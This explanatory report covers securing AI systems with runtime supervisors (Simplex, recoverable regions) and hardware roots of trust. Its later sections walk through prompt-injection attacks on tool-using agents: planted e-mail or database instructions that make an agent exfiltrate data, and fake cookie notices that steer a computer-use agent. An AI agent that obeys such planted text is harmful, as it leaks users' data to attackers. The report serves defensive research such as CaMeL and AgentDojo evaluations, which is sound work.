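# Securing AI systems with trusted hardware and supervising software

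## The parts of an AI system and the ways they fail

An AI system is a computer system in which a trained model does part of the work. Sensors, databases or people supply the inputs, the model turns them into a prediction, text or a control signal, and other software or machinery acts on the result. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes the model as a single component connected to sensors, data storage and many other parts. The *AI component* is the trained model plus the code that runs it. A *functional failure* is an output of that component that makes the system do the wrong thing, whether the cause is an error, a fault or an attack.

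Engineers cannot remove every such failure by testing, so they add safeguards around the AI component. Some use conventional software that checks each output and can overrule it. Others use hardware that proves which programs are running, keeps data secret from the machine's operator, or repairs memory errors. Each safeguard addresses some risks but can itself break down or let an attacker in. Whether it is worth adding depends on how the AI component fails, which depends partly on what the component runs on.

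### From the model file down to the host

Unlike ordinary software, a model file usually contains no instructions that a processor can execute. According to *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of models that run on users' own devices, the file describes the model's layers (its mathematical operations) and stores the *weights*, the numbers set by training. A separate program, the inference engine, supplies the code for each operation. Someone can therefore change what the system does by altering a few weights, without changing any code. Some file formats can also carry executable code. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public repository for models.

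The inference engine is part of a wider layer of *serving software*. On a small device, this layer is little more than the engine. In a data centre, it also shares expensive chips among many customers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted language models, describes software that schedules requests, batches requests from different customers, and stores intermediate results so that when two prompts begin with the same text, it processes that text only once. A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip. Patel (2026), in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, argues that model compression, compiler and serving policy interact, and that nobody can predict a deployed model's performance from one of them alone.

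The *driver* is the part of the operating system that sends work to the chip. *Firmware* is code that runs on small control processors inside the chip. Nvidia publishes little about how its security firmware works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, intercepted the traffic between driver and chip and compared it with the company's patents. On the H100, a data-centre chip, the driver sends over firmware that Nvidia has signed. A security processor checks the signature before a second processor starts the firmware that manages the chip's resources.

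The chip is an *AI accelerator*, a processor built for model computation. Examples include graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in many phones. A data-centre GPU has its own fast memory, which must hold the weights unencrypted while the chip computes with them. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the same weights may stay loaded while one deployment answers millions of requests, so a thief with access to the memory can return repeatedly and assemble a copy from partial captures.

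The *host* is the ordinary computer, with its own processor and operating system, that controls the accelerator. The two commonly exchange weights, inputs and results over PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. If that traffic is unencrypted, someone with physical access can steal the model. Smith and Ingram cite the Hermes attack of 2021, which recovers entire neural networks this way. In a rented data centre, the company that serves the model controls only the software, while the cloud provider controls the hardware.

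### Why testing cannot exclude errors

A functional failure has one of three causes: the model errs on a valid input, a fault corrupts the computation, or an attacker causes one of these. In the first case, the input is genuine and the chip computes exactly what the weights specify, but the answer is wrong because the model learned a bad response to that input in training.

Testing every input beforehand is possible only for tiny programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports a test set-up, for a control algorithm already in use, that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine could take less than 24 hours to test every input to a program that reads three 8-bit integers and three yes/no flags, which have about 134 million combinations. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers, such as a level and a flow,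 has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. The set-up spent most of its time checking the answers. Without the checks, each core could run about a million cases per second, but the 32 cores would still need about 18,000 years to test every input to the two-number program.

Testers can settle for a sample and estimate how often the program fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA engineers writing in the early 1990s, worked out what that costs. If a tester runs *n* copies of a program until *r* failures have appeared, and replaces each copy that fails, the expected duration is

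D = μ · r / n

where μ is the mean time to failure. Life-critical uses such as aircraft control have demanded failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which means a μ of about 10¹⁰ hours. To see one copy fail once would then take some 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114.

The same formula shows where testing does work. If a program fails once in 10,000 hours on average, ten copies should produce a failure in about six weeks, and for many products that level of reliability is good enough. But the calculation holds only if the test inputs resemble those in real operation, and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Someone who finds the one input in a billion that triggers a bad response can use it to make the model fail every time.

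The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, but engineers can read that software as well as test it, and can trace a branch in the code back to the requirement it implements. They can't read a neural network this way. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the Common Criteria (an international scheme for certifying product security), attributes the difficulty to the certification method itself. A conventional claim lists functions and versions, which evaluators test one by one. A network's behaviour is learned, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them. Its version also changes whenever its weights do, which puts earlier test results in doubt.

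*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) mentions two further obstacles for testers. They often have no independent way to tell what the right output was (the "oracle problem"), and they have no reliable way to tell when they have tested enough. To address the second, some researchers have tried counting how many of a network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates, much as conventional testers count the lines of code that a test executes. However, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which tests with higher neuron coverage did not necessarily find more faults.

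A mathematical proof would give stronger assurance than testing on any sample. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks, and presents monitoring of the running system as a complement. A proof covers only the property that somebody has written down. A property such as "the water stays below this line" is easy to write down, but nobody has a comparable statement of what makes an answer to an arbitrary question correct.

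### Faults and attacks

A fault corrupts the computation when something beneath the model makes the result differ from what the weights and input should produce. The simplest case is a *bit flip*, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, by accident or through an attack. With *error-correcting code* (ECC), memory stores extra bits so that it can detect and repair a small number of bit flips. ECC does not catch a wrong number produced by a defect in the arithmetic or control circuits, which the memory then stores unchanged.

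In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, mostly researchers at Nvidia, use an industry classification with four outcomes for a hardware fault. The fault may leave the output unaffected; the hardware may correct it; the hardware may detect it but be unable to repair it; or the output may be wrong with no indication from the hardware, which is called *silent data corruption*. The team simulated permanent defects in the logic of a data-centre GPU whose memory had ECC. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption and 28,000 ended with the program hanging or the hardware raising an alarm, so nearly half of the cases in which a defect had any effect came with no warning. The simulation does not measure how often such defects occur in practice. For that they cite the training of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, in which silent corruption caused 1.4% of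 unexpected GPU interruptions. That figure includes only the corruption that somebody eventually noticed. Faults may also come and go, and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) mentions temperature, workload and power fluctuations as triggers.

Software can be at fault too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a few weeks in which users complained that the company's Claude models had got worse. Engineers found three bugs in the infrastructure. One sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of one model's requests. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug, previously hidden by a workaround, that sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline,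 and because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. Patel's remark about interacting layers concerns performance, but it evidently applies to errors as well.

An attacker can deliberately cause either kind of failure. A doctored input makes the model err. Tampering with the weights, libraries or memory corrupts the computation, as bit-flip attacks do by changing chosen bits. Smith and Ingram argue that if an intruder already has access to the surrounding system, attacking that system is often more practical than calculating a deceptive input. They also think attackers' goals are shifting. Besides the usual goals of gaining privileges and spreading through a network, an attacker may want to make the model slower, less accurate or more prone to false alarms.

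The *attack surface* of a system is all the points at which an attacker can try to enter it, influence it or extract data from it. Serving software can have a large attack surface because much of it relies on a trusted network that the operator must provide, according to *InferD* (2026), which cites a study of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services that found authentication widely absent. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes how an intruder on an open server can use up expensive computing time, copy or poison the models and, with some workflow tools, run any code on the host. A *cyber risk profile* is the set of attacks a system is open to, with the likelihood and consequence of each.

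Security engineers usually sort those consequences under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), from the European standards body ETSI, gives the usual definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. Integrity means that information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can access the system when they need it. A breach of confidentiality may not affect the system's outputs. For instance, information can leak through a *side channel*, such as timing, power use, radiation or shared resources, while the system keeps working normally.

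### A tank and a hosted language model

Two systems with very different risks illustrate this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives a small example in which a learned controller operates the inflow switch of a water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Suppose that in a real plant, a neural network on an edge device (a small computer installed beside the equipment) reads the water level and sets the inflow, and the water must not rise above 10 m.

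An attacker here most wants to cause a wrong output, because opening the valve at the wrong moment floods the plant. An outage is the second goal, and the damage depends on whether the valve closes when the device fails. The network is so small that its weights would probably sell for little, but a thief with a copy could take their time searching for readings that make it err. Leaked data would reveal little more than the plant's working hours.

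Suppose the level stands at 9.8 m and the network opens the valve fully. The readings may have been unlike any in its training, a bit flip may have turned a small weight into a huge one, or someone may have changed that weight through the maintenance port. Engineers would call the first two safety failures and the third a security failure, but the log shows the same level, command and flood in each case. The cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to retrain the network, replace a memory chip or look for an intruder.

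A *supervisor* is conventional software or logic that checks an AI component and can block or replace its output. On the tank, it could calculate whether the network's proposed inflow would raise the water above 10 m before the next decision, and block the command if so. A *fallback controller*, which is simple and well verified, then takes over. Here it might just close the valve. The supervisor runs the same check regardless of which of the three failures occurred inside the network.

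The second system is a customer-service assistant that a company runs on a hosted language model. The model has tools, which are functions such as searching a mailbox or issuing a refund that other software carries out when the model calls them. The provider runs the model on accelerators that serve other customers at the same time. Zhou and colleagues list who might attack such a service and why. Someone who wants a wrong output can hijack the model's task by planting text in a web page or e-mail that the model will read. Users may try to extract the weights, which are among the provider's most valuable assets, through the ordinary interface. Another customer on the same accelerators may infer people's prompts through a side channel, in this case small differences in response time. A flood of expensive requests can cause an outage or a ruinous bill.

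They also count the provider as a possible adversary, who could read customers' data, substitute a cheaper model or misreport usage. There is little research on this. In their survey, 44.2% of the studies concern the model's behaviour, while 13.3% concern service integrity (whether customers get the model and the bill they agreed to), availability and cost, or accountability. They included only a selection of the work on behaviour, so the real imbalance may well be larger.

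Hardware can give a customer who doubts the provider some evidence about a machine he cannot inspect. A *hardware root of trust* is a small hardware part that everyone has to trust without further proof, and checks on everything else start from it. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's root of trust relies partly on a unique key that the manufacturer burns into each chip. *Secure boot* blocks unsigned code from starting, and *measured boot* records a fingerprint of each piece of code as it starts. *Remote attestation* lets a distant party check signed evidence of which hardware and software is running. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates so that not even the operating system can read or change the code and data inside. *Confidential computing* means processing data inside an attested TEE, where the machine's operator cannot see it.

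The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for such a guarantee to hold. In Nvidia's design, it extends beyond the chip to the virtual machine that prepares data for the GPU, so an intruder in that virtual machine also undermines the chip's protection. The guarantee does not cover availability, since whoever controls the host can stop the service at will. Zhou and colleagues found no hardware or cryptographic protection against the provider that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

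### Three positions

Some engineers argue that supervising the model with a simple, verified program that can overrule it gives more safety than any attempt to perfect the model. Others want to anchor trust in hardware. They argue that software cannot prove its own integrity on a machine that somebody else controls, so proof, secrecy and fault detection have to begin in the chip. A third group distrusts every added layer. They argue that each supervisor, driver and security processor enlarges the attack surface and is a liability until someone shows that it removes more risk than it adds.

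They disagree on three questions: whether a supervisor survives an attack on the component it supervises, whether hardware faults change what a model does or mostly have no noticeable effect among its billions of numbers, and whether trusted hardware stays secure against someone who has physical possession of the machine.

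## The case for a simple supervisor around the AI component

Engineers who favour supervision accept that the AI component will sometimes fail, so they focus on a second, much simpler program that can recover from whatever the first one does. The argument usually goes back to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), an article by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. Crenshaw's dissertation (2008), whose committee Sha chaired, describes Sha's design as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

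### Relying on a component that nobody can verify

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a much faster one that is too complicated to prove correct. A small checking program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass whether they are in order. If the fast program delivers a sorted list before a deadline, the system uses that list. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the items. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would still hold if a person did the fast sorting.

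Hospitals already depend on a component of this kind. After major surgery, a patient may press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Sha remarks that nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump as a whole has to be safe.

Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether a given command is the right one. In Sha's design, the supervisor only has to establish that the simple controller could still bring the system back after the command. It always rejects commands that might lead to instability and allows all others, including poor ones.

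Butler and Finelli calculated that demonstrating life-critical reliability directly is infeasible, since even 10,000 copies of a program would have to run for more than a century. With a supervisor in place, engineers need such demanding proof only for the supervisor and the fallback controller, which may be small enough to verify mathematically.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and new to that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. Both controllers are conventional software, so the 777 is a precedent for the architecture but doesn't provide evidence about learned components.

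Sha also lists three conditions that still need proof: faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them, the simple component must run on time, and it must work despite every fault that the designers have decided to allow for. On the tank, the timing condition could fail if the network and its supervisor share one small computer, because a network stuck in a loop may use up the processor's time and keep the check from running. An attacker who can rewrite the supervisor breaks the first condition. One project that Sha describes would put the simple controller on its own programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot reach it, so even this position relies partly on hardware.

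### The recoverable region

The version of this design used for machines is the *Simplex architecture*. At each time step, the untrusted controller, here a neural network, proposes a command. The supervisor, called the decision logic, predicts the state the system would be in after that command. It allows the command only if the fallback controller could still keep the system safe from that state. Otherwise, it discards the command and the fallback controller takes over.

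The set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe is the *recoverable region*. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it exactly. Let f(s, a) be the state one step after command a in state s, let β(s) be the command that the fallback controller would give, and let U be the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set for which

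if s ∈ R, then f(s, β(s)) ∈ R, and R ∩ U = ∅

The first condition means that once the fallback controller takes over inside R, it keeps the system in R. The second means that R contains no unsafe state. The definition does not involve the network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof.

Nobody can list every state of a real machine, so engineers describe the region with a formula. If the system behaves roughly linearly under the fallback controller, the standard choice is a level set of a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity resembling stored energy that never rises while the fallback controller is in charge:

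V(x) = xᵀPx ≤ c

Here x lists how far each variable is from its target, and the matrix P gives each a weight. The states that satisfy the inequality fill an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two variables. Since V cannot rise, a system that is inside the ellipse when the fallback controller takes over will stay inside it. Engineers choose the largest c that keeps the whole ellipse within the safety limits. The fallback controller will therefore never let the system cross those limits, provided it takes over in time and the model of the machine is accurate.

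For example, suppose a trolley on a rail must stay within 2 m of a mark. Its distance from the mark is e, its speed away from the mark is v, and the fallback controller applies an acceleration of −e/4 − v. A suitable function is V = e² + 4v², for which P has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rate of change is 2ev + 8v(−e/4 − v) = −8v², which is never positive. The largest ellipse within the limit has c = 4, since e then reaches 2 m when v is zero. If the trolley is 1.5 m from the mark and moving away at 0.5 m/s, V is 3.25 and the network may stay in control. At the same distance and 1.5 m/s, V is 11.25, and the fallback controller could not stop the trolley until it was about 2.3 m from the mark. A supervisor that checked only position would treat both cases alike.

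The supervisor also has to allow for what happens between checks. Phan and colleagues give three ways to do this: shrink the region by the farthest the state could move in one step, simulate one step ahead, or compute every state the system could reach in that step. The third is reachability analysis. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* presents it as a concrete basis for switching decisions, provided the calculation can finish in the time available while the system runs.

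### When the tank's supervisor must act

Shrinking the region for the tank takes simple arithmetic. Suppose the inflow can raise the water by at most 0.2 m a minute, the valve takes 3 minutes to close, and the supervisor checks the level once a minute. The fallback controller closes the valve. To be safe, the engineers assume that water keeps flowing in at the full rate until the valve has closed, which could raise the level by 0.6 m. The valve must therefore start to close by the time the water reaches 9.4 m.

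The supervisor may, however, check just before the water reaches its threshold, and then another minute passes before it checks again. It has to subtract that minute too:

10 − 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 9.2 m

The supervisor must switch once the water level passes 9.2 m. If the sensor can err by 0.1 m, a reading of 9.1 m may mean the water is already at 9.2 m, so the threshold is a reading of 9.1 m.

A supervisor that only tested whether the water would pass 10 m before the next check would act too late. At 9.7 m it would let the valve stay fully open, because the water would reach only 9.9 m in the next minute. It would then block the next command, but the slow valve could let in another 0.6 m, raising the water to 10.5 m.

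The calculation holds whatever goes wrong inside the network, provided its figures are correct. If someone installs a larger pump that raises the water by 0.3 m a minute, the correct threshold, assuming no sensor error, becomes 8.8 m, and a supervisor that still uses 9.2 m allows the water to reach 10.4 m. If the level sensor sticks at 5 m, the supervisor never intervenes. If the network reads the same sensor, both receive the wrong level, which is a good reason to give the supervisor its own sensor.

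Closing the valve isn't always safe either. The tank in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* must not run dry, and a fallback controller that kept the valve shut permanently would eventually let that happen. The supervisor therefore also needs a lower limit on the tank's level and a rule for returning control to the network.

### Tests with neural networks

In the original Simplex design, a controller that had made an unrecoverable proposal stayed off until a person switched it back on. Phan and colleagues let the supervisor return control automatically, but on a stricter condition than the one for taking it away, because a single threshold for both decisions could make the system switch back and forth between controllers. In the tank example, ignoring sensor error, the supervisor might wait until the water has fallen to 8.2 m, so that the network gets at least five minutes before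 the level can pass 9.2 m again.

The designers tested this in simulation on a small rover that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback controller brakes to a stop, turns to a safe heading and moves off again. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs up to 0.2 m to stop. They added a safety margin of 0.2 m and another centimetre for anything that protrudes between two sensors. At top speed, the supervisor therefore takes over if the next command would bring the nearest obstacle closer than 0.41 m, and it gives control back at 0.81 m.

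The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback controller took over in 456 of the runs. During those interventions, the software kept computing what the network would have done, penalised the unrecoverable proposals and retrained the network on them. The team then tested the original and retrained networks without a supervisor from 1,000 starting points. The original network reached the target 865 times and made an unrecoverable proposal in 100 runs. After about 71,000 updates, the retrained network reached the target 970 times and made such a proposal in 8 runs, so the rover still needs its supervisor.

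Their second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin. No controller can take insulin back once the pump has delivered it, so the fallback is to switch the pump off. The team deliberately used a badly trained network. The supervisor had to step in during 250 of the first 400 runs but, because of the retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600. Phan and colleagues define a state as recoverable if the patient's blood sugar will not fall too low with the pump off, so the guarantee does not cover the high blood sugar that may result if the pump stays off.

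A network trained behind a supervisor that silently corrects it may come to depend on that supervisor completely. A test on a simulated pendulum compared two ways of handling unrecoverable commands that the network proposed during training. One method replaced each such command with the fallback controller's safe command and trained on the replacement. The other kept the bad command as a training example with a heavy penalty, then ended the run safely. After a million time steps of training with each method, the networks from the first proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those from the second proposed none.

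All of these fallback controllers are simple. A group of fast aircraft that must avoid one another may need a more sophisticated one, which is hard to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace the advance proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Replacing the advance proof makes the approach more widely applicable, but the checking program must do more of the work and be trusted more.

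More recent work keeps the same structure. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies it to following a planned path and makes it a regular task of the decision module to return control once the system is safe and stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes the arrangement as separating capability from authority, because the network proposes high-performance behaviour but can affect the physical system only if the supervisor allows it.

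*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centre line. A supervisor built by Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, estimates the same distance by conventional means. According to the Assured Autonomy project, Collins tried the supervisor on a Boeing system called Deep Taxi. Its design follows the ASTM F3269 standard. It uses satellite positioning by default, switches to a program that detects the painted line when that is more accurate, and relies on measured accelerations if neither is available. The supervisor can let the aircraft continue, slow it down or stop it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the supervisor time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless stops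 on a runway.

To provoke failures, Cofer's team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs Cofer presents, the supervisor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These individual demonstrations, reported without failure rates, show that the supervisor can catch a defect that engineers planted, but not how often it would miss one they had not thought of.

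Although three conventional methods can already locate the aircraft, the network is presumably still useful because good steering requires a precise position all the time. The supervisor can probably manage with a cruder estimate, since it only needs to establish that the aircraft will stay on the pavement. Simplex works best when safety requires much less information than performance does.

### Supervising a language model's tools

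A supervisor can't use a sensor to check a language model's text as it could check a physical level, but it can control what the model does with its tools. The customer-service assistant reads e-mails from strangers, one of which may tell it to forward the whole mailbox. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the model receives the user's request and the stranger's text in a single stream, and that nobody knows a reliable way to make it follow instructions in the request and ignore those in the stranger's text. Training a second model to recognise planted instructions would not be enough for Willison, who considers even a 99% detection rate a failure because an attacker will look for the other 1%.

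In 2023 he had proposed dividing the work between two models. A *privileged* model sees only the user's request and decides which tools to call. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Text planted by an attacker then cannot make the system take an extra step, though it can still corrupt the data that passes through a legitimate step, for example by getting the quarantined model to report the attacker's address as the customer's.

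CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds conventional software to deal with this. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder. Before any model sees the e-mail, the privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the e-mail, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there. An interpreter runs the program line by line and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The e-mail is untrusted, so the address inside it is untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows messages only to known addresses and Bob's isn't one of them, the interpreter can ask the user for permission.

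In Simplex terms, both models are untrusted, the interpreter is the supervisor, and the fallback is to refuse or ask. A policy for the assistant's refund tool might permit refunds only to the card that paid for the order, and only up to the order's price. An attacker could then not send the money elsewhere by planting an e-mail, even one that completely deceived the quarantined model.

The usual test for such defences is *AgentDojo* (2024), which offers 97 everyday tasks and 70 tools in simulated workplaces and plants an attacker's instructions in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks there with comparable task performance. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that completion rates under attack need careful interpretation, because in some AgentDojo tasks the planted text overwrites information the task requires,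 such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. Those tasks could not be completed under any defence.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) provide newer figures in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They rearranged AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent passes parts of each task to specialised agents, such as one for e-mail and one for the calendar. They ran CaMeL without data policies, so it protected only the plan. They tested each of five models on 949 attacks without CaMeL, with a separate CaMeL around each agent, and with multi-CaMeL, which also protects the messages between agents. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

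| Model | No CaMeL | Separate CaMeLs | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The two models that were easiest to attack gained most from CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so CaMeL brought no measurable benefit to that model on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not be immune, because attackers who could adapt their methods in a large public competition found a successful attack on every leading model tested. Even zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, which may be too high for a system that handles thousands of e-mails a day. The better argument for CaMeL is structural, because an instruction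 that never reaches the planning model cannot change the plan.

The few attacks that got past the separate CaMeLs all worked the same way. In one demonstration, the team asked three agents to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants' details. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the coordinator sends as a trusted instruction. The messaging agent's planning model treated the planted instruction as part of its task and wrote a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

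Multi-CaMeL closes this gap by sending instructions and data separately and rejecting any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Supervising every component was not enough because the flaw was in how the components passed text to one another. Likewise, a Simplex proof about one controller may not hold in a plant where several controllers share a pipe.

CaMeL's interpreter also hasn't been verified, as Sha's argument requires of the simple part. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, it can miss some indirect dependencies and treat a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. Programmers can presumably fix this, but until someone proves the interpreter correct, CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than the sorting example's.

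On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeLs lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the first drop was 13.4 points and the second was less than 1. These losses contrast with the comparable performance on AgentDojo, though the tasks and the arrangement of agents were different. The smaller loss for stronger models suggests that the loss may shrink as models get better at planning.

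Most of the failures came from fixing the plan too early, although the fixed plan was itself a safeguard against another kind of functional failure. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected in a file, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the privileged model wrote before it had any information about the file's contents. In several cases an agent could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The program could then carry on with the wrong data because the plan didn't include a check for this.

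### Tasks with no safe region to check

Sha's argument requires a boundary that a simple program can compute. The tank's boundary is expressed in metres and the rover's in braking distance. For many of the jobs people give AI components, nobody has found such a boundary.

A supervisor can check who the customer-service assistant e-mails, but not whether the e-mail accurately describes the company's returns policy. CaMeL doesn't try to check accuracy. If the quarantined model misreads a complaint, or planted text leads it to write a misleading summary, the interpreter will still deliver the summary to an approved recipient.

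Perception poses a similar problem. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a taxiway, because satellite positioning provides an independent position check. It is harder for a network that looks for pedestrians, because a supervisor would have to find pedestrians itself to tell when the network had missed one.

The boundary can disappear even for actions when an agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, point out that a command to send an e-mail has a clear meaning that a policy can refer to, but a command to click at a certain position on the screen could log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. They therefore left out the data policies and kept only the advance plan. The plans contained on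 average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the system retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some small open models did better with it than without.

The plan still kept out injected instructions, but an attacker could place a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent might click on it because the plan included a branch for dismissing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They tried cross-checks, such as comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code or asking a second model, and developed attacks against both kinds. They argue that any such defence will be probabilistic, which is also Willison's objection to filters.

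Supporters of supervision can answer that the supervisor doesn't have to recognise a good answer if the designers limit the harm a bad one can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives much the same advice. Kate, its technical director for security of AI research, said in an interview with Powell for the professional body BCS that nobody can realistically test every capability or vulnerability of an AI system as one tests traditional software. She advises designing systems to contain the effects of failures, whether deliberate or accidental. She mentions separating agents by privilege and filtering their inputs as defences against planted instructions. She also describes a tension between getting value from AI and limiting what it may act upon.

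For the assistant, this could mean a ceiling on refunds, a delay before large ones, and no access to other customers' records. A program can check all of these, and together they form a kind of safe region that covers money and data but not whether the assistant's statements are true. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong date for a legal deadline and the customer misses it, these limits do not prevent the harm.

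The reply also assumes that a safe fallback exists. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* stresses that the fallback controller need not do everything the network does. It must still do something safe, and what is safe depends on the machine. An aircraft can stop on a taxiway but has to keep flying once it is in the air.

### When a supervisor is too cautious

A supervisor that errs on the safe side will sometimes overrule a harmless command. The mathematics alone can cause this, because the ellipse is easy to check but leaves out some recoverable states. For example, if the trolley is 1.5 m from the mark and moving away at 1 m/s, V is 6.25, which puts it outside the ellipse. The supervisor therefore switches, even though the fallback controller could have stopped the trolley from there at 1.98 m, just within the limit.

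Engineers can recover some of this room with better information. For the tank, they assumed full inflow until the valve had closed. If they measure the valve and find that the flow falls steadily over the three minutes, only 0.3 m of water enters in that time, and the threshold on the reading can rise from 9.1 m to 9.4 m. This more precise calculation depends on the valve still behaving that way as it ages.

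A supervisor can also close the valve because of a false alarm. If it checks every minute and one reading in 10,000 wrongly shows a high level, this will happen about once a week. It could wait for a second high reading before closing the valve, but its threshold would then have to be lower by another minute's inflow.

The harm from an unnecessary switch depends on the fallback controller. In the rover simulation, fewer than 5% of runs needed an intervention, but in those runs the fallback controller drove for about 156 time steps, or 16 seconds. That is longer than the network's average run without a supervisor, which lasted about 139 steps. On a runway, a needless stop is itself a hazard, so Cofer's team added the command to slow down.

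With a language model, the interruption is often a question to the user. According to Willison, CaMeL's developers acknowledge as a limitation that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that people who must constantly approve actions start to approve everything. Kate similarly told Powell that clicking "approve" without understanding is no real mitigation. If users approve everything, CaMeL still keeps planted text from adding steps to the plan, but it no longer reliably stops a legitimate step from sending a document to the attacker's address.

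## The case for anchoring trust in hardware

A supervisor protects the tank only while it is still the program the engineers installed. If an intruder replaces it with a version that allows every command, the proofs about the original no longer apply. The same is true if the intruder replaces the network, the driver or the operating system. Engineers who want to anchor trust in hardware therefore start by asking how someone, perhaps in another country, can find out what a machine is really running.

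A machine's own software cannot prove that it hasn't been tampered with. A tampered driver can return the genuine driver's fingerprint instead of its own. A scanning program reads files through the operating system, so a tampered operating system can give it clean copies. Another program could check the operating system, but that program would need checking too. The chain of checks has to end at something software cannot change, which in practice means circuits and keys that the manufacturer builds into a chip.

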